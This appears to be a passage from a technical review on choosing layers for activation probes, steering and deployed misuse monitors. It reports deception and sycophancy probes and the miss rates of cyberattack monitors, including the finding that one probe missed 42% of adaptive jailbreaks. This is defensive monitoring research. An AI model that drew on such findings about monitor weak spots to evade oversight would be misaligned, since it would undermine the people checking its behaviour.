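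### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. The table shows the AUROC of the best probe and the steering effect of the mean difference at four of the ten depths in LLaMA. The effects are in log units and are measured differently for the two properties.

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
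|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness is easy to read at layer 28, but steering there has almost no effect. Sentiment steering, by contrast, is strongest late in the network. Part of this difference may come from how the outcomes are measured. Late steering can directly raise the scores of words such as "great", whereas truthfulness is measured by the likelihood of whole answers.

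The side-effect budget also varied by layer, because the researchers set it from the mean difference at each one. For truthfulness in LLaMA, it rose from 0.0004 nats at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. Steering failed at layer 28 despite the much larger budget, which strengthens the case that truthfulness steering fades with depth. Increases in steering's effect with depth are harder to interpret, because a larger budget could also explain them.

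In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found a difference between layers in one diffusion language model but not in another. Such models start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps. The two models, MDLM and SEDD, each have 124 million parameters and 12 layers, with the same architecture and training data but different training losses. The team probed every layer for sentiment, then steered three layers at a time using features from sparse autoencoders and measured how much this could change the share of positive texts.

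In MDLM, probing accuracy barely varied between layers 5 and 11, while steering clearly worked better at the earlier of these layers. Probing accuracy was 82.7% at layer 5, peaked at 84.7% at layer 8, and was 84.4% at layer 11. Steering produced a swing of 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7, which fell steadily to 60 at layers 9 to 11. The steering comparison did not include layers before 5, so the best range could start even earlier.

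SEDD showed no such split. Probing was best at layer 11, and the swing was 91 points at layers 8 to 10, compared with 39 at layers 5 to 7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early changes in MDLM have more effect because more blocks amplify them. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has the same number of blocks and the opposite pattern. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the training loss. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

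### When later layers compensate

A direction can fail all three tests even though the output reads from it. Suppose a layer stores a value $x$ in two coordinates, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The next block adds $r_2 - r_1$ to the first coordinate, and the output then reads only that coordinate. Normally the two coordinates are equal, so the block adds nothing. If an analyst sets $r_1$ to zero, the block restores it to $x$. If the analyst adds 5 to $r_1$, the block subtracts 5. The derivative of the output with respect to $r_1$ is also zero. Yet removing $x$ from both coordinates, or changing the first coordinate after the block, changes the output.

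Something similar may happen in real models. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering one layer along a probe's direction was ineffective because later layers corrected for the change, but steering seven layers at once worked.

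With the mean difference, steering a single layer was enough, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's results. The model responded to this direction for the same emotion, which shows that the failure at one layer was due to the probe's direction. The mean difference also affected other emotions less than the probe's direction did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller. Steering commonly affects other emotions. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, so a test should measure related properties as well as the target.

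Steering seven layers adds more in total than steering one, so it could succeed just by pushing harder. A fair comparison would give both the same side effect on neutral text. It would also help to follow the change through the network. If $r_m$ and $r_m'$ are the residual streams at a later layer $m$ without and with steering, then

$$c_m = w^\top (r_m' - r_m)$$

is how much of the push remains along $w$. There are several cases to separate:

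- If $c_m$ shrinks towards zero, later blocks are cancelling the push. If random pushes of the same size shrink just as fast, the model is damping disturbances in general and not correcting this property.
- If $c_m$ keeps its size but the output doesn't change, the later layers probably make little use of the direction.
- If $c_m$ keeps its size while the stream grows much longer, normalisation makes the push a smaller share of what each block receives. A stronger push, or one at a later layer, can test for this.

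If intervening on a direction at one layer does not change the output, then the output did not depend on that direction at that layer and strength, while the rest of the network was free to react. The network may still use the property through another direction, or recover it from other tokens. After an ablation, fitting a new probe at a later layer shows whether the property has become readable again. If it has, the next step is to ablate it at every later layer and token. The case that the network ignores the property is much stronger if the output still does not change, but does change after an intervention of the same size on a property known to matter.

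## Choosing a layer, or reading several at once

The choice of layer depends on the purpose, because a layer that is good for detecting a property can be poor for changing it. One can compare layers for detection by how well a probe performs on labelled texts, but for steering one has to compare how intervening at each layer changes the model's behaviour. For a monitor on a deployed model, the choice also has to account for a compute budget and for inputs unlike the monitor's training data.

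### Choosing a layer for detection

The simplest rule is to fix the depth before looking at any results. This needs no selection data and avoids picking a layer because it scored well by chance. It also loses little performance when the depth profile is broad, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, where AUROC at a preset depth was on average within 0.004 of the best layer's.

Reusing a relative depth chosen for another model is less safe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 39%. Bajwa and Poesio used the same source of training data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose layer 20 of 32, or 62%. The two teams also scored the layers differently, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

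Bajwa and Poesio fitted a mean-difference probe to activations averaged over tokens at each of the 32 layers, then chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. This was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They used only training data to choose the layer, so the choice can't inflate the scores on the evaluation sets.

Its weakness is that it finds the best layer for only one kind of probe. Bajwa and Poesio also used the chosen layers for logistic regression and last-token probes, and a last-token probe worked best for sycophancy. The layer where token averages separate the classes most clearly may not be the best layer for a last-token probe. It is safer to select the layer using the same estimator and pooling rule as the final probe.

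For deception, the choice of layer hardly mattered on data like the training data, where AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. But scores this close don't help in choosing a layer for harder data. On role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the best probe at layer 12 reached only 0.706, and another layer in that range might have done better or worse. An analyst could rank these layers on a small labelled sample from a second source, provided that sample is kept out of the final test.

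### The error from picking the best score

Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every one of them. An analyst scores all the probes on 200 test texts. Each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the truth:

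$$80 + 2.07 \times 2.83 \approx 86.$$

The analyst would report 86% for a layer that is no better than the others.

Real layers don't have independent errors, because the same texts tend to be hard at every layer. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors at any two layers. Each error then has a shared part, with a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which is highest. Only the layer's own part inflates the maximum:

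$$\text{inflation} \approx 2.07 \times 2.83 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

| Correlation between layers | Average inflation (points) | Average reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 84.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 81.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 80.6% |

A single value of $\rho$ is a simplification, since distant layers usually have less in common than neighbouring ones.

The analyst can remove the inflation by picking the layer on one set of texts and scoring it on another. The errors on the second set are independent of the choice, so the reported accuracy is 80% on average. When there are too few labels to split, the analyst can instead use nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer again within each training fold and scores it on the fold left out.

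Neither method makes the choice of layer more accurate. If one layer had a true accuracy of 82%, the other 31 had 80%, and their errors were independent, an analyst using 200 texts to choose would find the better layer only about 11% of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the figure would be a little over half. A wrong choice would lower accuracy by just two points, though, which is another reason not to read much into exactly which layer scores highest.

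The same problem affects every other option an analyst tries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median starting point. The starting point that did best on the test data was often much better still, but reporting its score would have meant choosing on the test data. The design of the probe mattered more. At the median starting point, the test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best design.

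For detection, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Divide the labelled texts into training, selection and test sets, keep related texts together, and take at least part of the test set from another source.
2. At every layer, fit the kind of probe that will be used in the end, and tune its penalty separately at each layer.
3. On the selection set, find the best layer and then the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of it. The standard error should be that of the difference between the two layers on the same texts.
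4. Score that layer once on the test set, and publish the whole curve next to the result.

With only 50 texts for choosing a layer, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 5.7 points, so a layer fixed in advance is likely to do as well as one found by searching.

### Choosing layers for steering

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each one and measure the effect. Bajwa and Poesio added the mean difference at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the behaviour was present in a transcript that did not contain it. They measured how much steering shifted the model's preference for "yes" over "no", as a fraction of the gap in that preference between transcripts with and without the behaviour. They chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

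The steering blocks were layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for both high stakes and sycophancy. For the latter two, the best layer for detection came nine or ten layers after the steering block ended. Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy would have missed these blocks.

A layer should be chosen by its effect on the outcome that ultimately matters. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes at double strength moved the model's yes-or-no answers by 1.34 times the full gap. But its written replies barely changed, and another model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. Steering at a layer chosen for its effect on yes-or-no answers may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

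#### The layer where accuracy rises fastest

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used a probe's depth profile in a different way. They wanted to steer LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, between anger and joy. At each layer they computed

$$\Delta\mathrm{acc}_l = \mathrm{acc}_l - \mathrm{acc}_{l-1}$$

and steered at the three layers with the largest increases. The idea is to intervene where the emotion is just becoming readable, which leaves many later layers to respond. They used three layers because a single best layer may be "one lucky spike".

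Steering clearly changed the emotional tone of the sentences. Three people rated the tone from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive), and the averages were 7.3 for joy and 1.1 for anger. However, the angry sentences were mostly incoherent, scoring 2.4 out of 10 for coherence. Choi and Weber tried no other selection rule, so although these layers work, we can't tell whether they work better than others.

Chance spikes in accuracy can also mislead the rule, because they produce large increases. If the errors at neighbouring layers have correlation $\rho$, the increase has a standard error $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that of a single score, so it is noisier than the accuracy unless $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

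#### The spread of differences between pairs

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing layers without trial steering. It uses pairs of prompts, one with the target trait and one without. At each layer, it standardises the activations at the last prompt token and takes the difference within each pair. It scores the layer by how widely these differences spread, measured by the length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that joins all the points. It selects the layers with the longest trees and steers with the ordinary mean difference.

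It isn't obvious why a large spread should be good. Adding the same vector to every difference leaves the tree unchanged, so the score ignores the average difference, which is what steering uses. Standardisation brings the average back in, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect. Take one coordinate with a total variance of 1, class averages that are $\Delta$ apart, and a correlation $c$ between the two members of a pair within their classes. The differences then have a variance of

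$$2(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta^2}{4}\right).$$

A larger gap between the classes therefore lowers the score. The factor $1-c$ may explain why the rule works. In the earliest layers, the last token's representation contains little of what distinguishes the two prompts, so $c$ is close to 1 and the spread is small. The rule therefore avoids layers where steering would have little effect. In Llama-3-8B, steering at early layers left the model's answers almost unchanged.

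The team compared the rule with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours layers where the classes are far apart and the differences point the same way. They ran 15 comparisons on six personality traits, steering each of five models at one, two or three layers at once. The rule did better than LayerNavigator in seven, worse in seven and equally well in one. A variant that first scales every difference to the same length did better in ten and worse in four. This variant discards the lengths of the differences, so its success is hard to reconcile with the argument that a layer's full spread is what matters.

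The choice of layer mattered only in some models. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering the one layer chosen by the variant gave the trait-matching answer an average probability of 71.8%, compared with 64.3% for LayerNavigator's layer. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, all the rules, including random choice, came within 0.7 points of one another when steering one layer.

Avoiding trial runs also saves little when choosing one layer to steer, because a model with 32 layers needs only 32 short trials. It saves more when choosing a set of layers, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32.

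A workable procedure for steering is:

1. Decide whether the aim is to change the model's answers about a text or the text it writes, and measure that.
2. Compute the mean difference at every layer and try each on a small selection set, at the same side effect on neutral text.
3. Take the best layer or a run of neighbouring layers. If it is a run, test the layers together, since effects measured one layer at a time may not add up.
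4. Confirm the result on new prompts, with a random direction and a preset depth for comparison.

### Reading several layers at once

A probe that reads several layers avoids having to choose one, and it can use information that no single layer offers in an easily readable form. The best-known early example is ELMo, which learned a weight for each of its layers, separately for every task:

$$v = \sum_l s_l\, r_l, \qquad \sum_l s_l = 1.$$

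In a transformer, this weighted average has little to add. Since the residual stream is a running sum,

$$\sum_l s_l\, r_l = e + \sum_k \Big(\sum_{l \ge k} s_l\Big)(a_k + m_k).$$

With positive weights, the average always scales down the contributions of later blocks relative to earlier ones. A linear probe on $v$ also applies the same direction to every layer, even if the property's direction changes with depth.

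Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, found that a weighted average of layers did worse than the best single layer in all 20 combinations of five classification tasks and four language models. Their method treats each layer as a node in a graph. Each node starts with its layer's average token vector and exchanges information with its neighbours through small learned functions. The method then pools the results into one vector. In the preferred version, the Cayley-Encoder, each node has four links and any two nodes are a few steps apart at most.

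| Method | Average accuracy over the 20 cases |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 55.2% |
| Weighted average of layers | 56.0% |
| Best single layer | 62.7% |
| MLP on the last layer | 79.8% |
| Cayley-Encoder | 87.9% |

The graph beats the last layer by almost 33 points, but an MLP that reads only the last layer already gains 25 of them. About three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from a better classifier, and at most the remaining eight points come from reading more layers. Ulanovski and colleagues did not report results for an MLP on the best single layer, which might close more of the gap.

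The 38% score for Llama3-8B's best single layer on a dataset of six emotions also looks low. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, reached 69% on a subset of the same dataset with a smaller model, using only a linear classifier and fixed pooling over tokens and layers.

The encoder adds at most 0.1% to a model's parameters, but it can still overfit to the dataset it is trained on. Ulanovski and colleagues trained it to judge how similar two sentences are, then tested it without further training on seven other datasets. It often beat the best single layer, but on biomedical sentences it scored 8 to 18 points lower than that layer in all four models, on a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation. In two of the models it also scored lower than the untrained last layer.

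#### Probes that select tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro combine the tokens within each layer, then combine the layers. Their smallest learned version scores each token vector $x_i$ as $\tanh(w^\top x_i)$, with a separate $w$ for each layer, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average. A second step of the same kind combines the layers. A larger version replaces both steps with self-attention, which also lets the vectors being combined influence one another.

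| Method, with Llama-3.2-3B | Added parameters | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on other data | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 29.7 ms |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 30.9 ms |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 ms |

ToxicChat is a collection of real prompts to chatbots, and F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. All three methods lose 12 to 20 F1 points when they are trained on data from other sources. The largest probe loses the least, so extra capacity did not make the probe less robust here.

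Without a probe, reading a prompt and producing a single token takes 26.4 ms. The largest probe adds 14 ms, which would hardly matter for a reply of several hundred tokens. A separate safety model with 7 billion parameters raised the total to 100 ms and tripled the peak memory.

These results don't show how much using several layers helps, because the comparison doesn't include a probe that weights tokens the same way but reads only one well-chosen layer. The closest comparison is with earlier work that cut the same language model at a selected layer and trained a classifier there. The self-attention probe was about half a point worse than that classifier on two sentiment datasets and 5.5 points better on the six emotions.

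Meyoyan and Del Corro also point out that the learned weights are spread over many layers, and they infer that the evidence is too. The design partly forces this result. Because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another. With the embedding and 28 layers, the largest possible weight for one layer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 28\,e^{-2}} = 0.21.$$

The limit is tighter for tokens. In a text of 500 tokens, no token can have more than 1.5% of the weight, so the method is close to plain averaging on long texts.

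Combining layers takes less compute if a separate probe is fitted at each one and only the scores are fed to a second classifier. Choi and Weber did this to predict whether a model had named the right emotion, and reached an AUROC of 0.81 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.87 in Mistral-7B. Their second classifier takes only one number per layer, whereas a linear probe on all the activations of a model with 32 layers of 4,096 values has 131,072 weights. The second classifier needs training texts that were not used to fit the first probes, or it will give too much weight to the layers whose probes overfitted most.

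Before adopting any of these methods, it makes sense to compare it with the best single layer, using the same token rule, classifier and amount of tuning for both. The same applies to the multilayer verbalizers described earlier, which put activations from 28 layers into words.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Monitoring probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. A linear probe on one of Llama-3.3-70B's activations needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, a million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report a reduction in compute of this size.

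Recent monitors read quite different depths:

| Probe | Layer | How the team chose it | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) | 22 of 80 | Scores of logistic regression probes | AUROC of 0.964 on role-play scenarios |
| High stakes (McKenzie and colleagues) | 31 of 80 | Cross-validated accuracy of an early design | Finds 43% of cases at 1% false alarms |
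| Cyberattack requests (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) | A middle layer | Fixed in advance | Misses 3% of attacks in very long prompts and 42% of adaptive jailbreaks |

The figures for the deception probe come from Bajwa and Poesio. Their own probe, on a model about a ninth of the size, reached only 0.706 on the same scenarios. They suggest that model size explains the gap in scores, but the training data and layer also differ.

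For a monitor, detection at a low false-alarm rate matters more than AUROC. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. In 100,000 conversations, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe of McKenzie and colleagues would find 43 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. The best language model they tested found 55% of real cases, so most of its alarms would also be false. They conclude that such a probe works better as a first filter. They also found that adding only 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting to the training data improved the probe.

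The Gemini probes show that the rule for combining tokens can matter far more than the layer. A linear probe that averaged over tokens at a middle layer missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A 100-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average. The probe the team selected reads the same layer, but it computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much.

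Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received about 8% of the prompts, gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The team did not test probes that read every layer, which researchers at Anthropic were using at about the same time.

#### A monitor that reads one layer at every token

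*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitor for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the residual stream entering block 26. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and produces a score at every token.

The team tested 648 configurations, which combined six probe designs, three layers and other settings. On validation data, three designs did best at layer 26 and three at layer 30. If one of these layers were much better than the other, all six designs would probably have done best there.

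With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign conversations, the monitor found 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out conversations and flagged 5.4% of the benign ones. A probe without memory found 83.3%. The results changed with the data:

- On 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source, it flagged only 0.56%.
- On single requests from another benchmark, it found 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the benign ones. At low false-alarm rates, three language models did better than the probe here.
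- On one outside company's held-out conversations, it flagged 19% of the benign ones, although the training data included conversations from the same company.

The probe required little extra compute. When it shared the model's four GPUs and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system then used five GPUs instead of four.

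For a monitor, the steps are:

1. Set the false-alarm rate that the service can tolerate, and compare layers by how much they detect at that rate.
2. Try a few layers spread through the middle of the network, and spend most of the effort on the token rule and the training data.
3. Set the threshold on data that resemble real use, then test it without changes on long inputs, new sources and deliberate attempts at evasion.
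4. Measure speed and memory in the system that serves the model, and decide which cases to pass to a more expensive check.
5. After every update to the model, test the probe again and refit it if necessary, because the activations may have changed.

### A checklist for judging a reported layer choice

- **Purpose.** A layer chosen for probe accuracy has no special claim to be the best one for steering.
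- **Separate data.** The texts used to choose the layer should not be the ones behind the reported score.
- **Number of attempts.** The count should include token rules, penalties, random seeds and components as well as layers.
- **The whole curve.** If neighbouring layers score within the error bars of the winner, the exact layer number means little.
- **The same probe.** The probe used for selection should match the final one in estimator, pooling and scaling.
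- **Exact location.** The report should say whether numbering starts at the embedding or the first block, and which component and tokens the probe reads.
- **Other data.** The chosen layer should still do well on texts from another source, and so should the baselines described earlier.
- **Simple alternatives.** A selection rule should beat a preset depth and a random layer, and a multilayer probe should beat the best single layer with an equally good classifier.
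- **Working conditions.** For a monitor, look for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate and for costs measured on the system in use.
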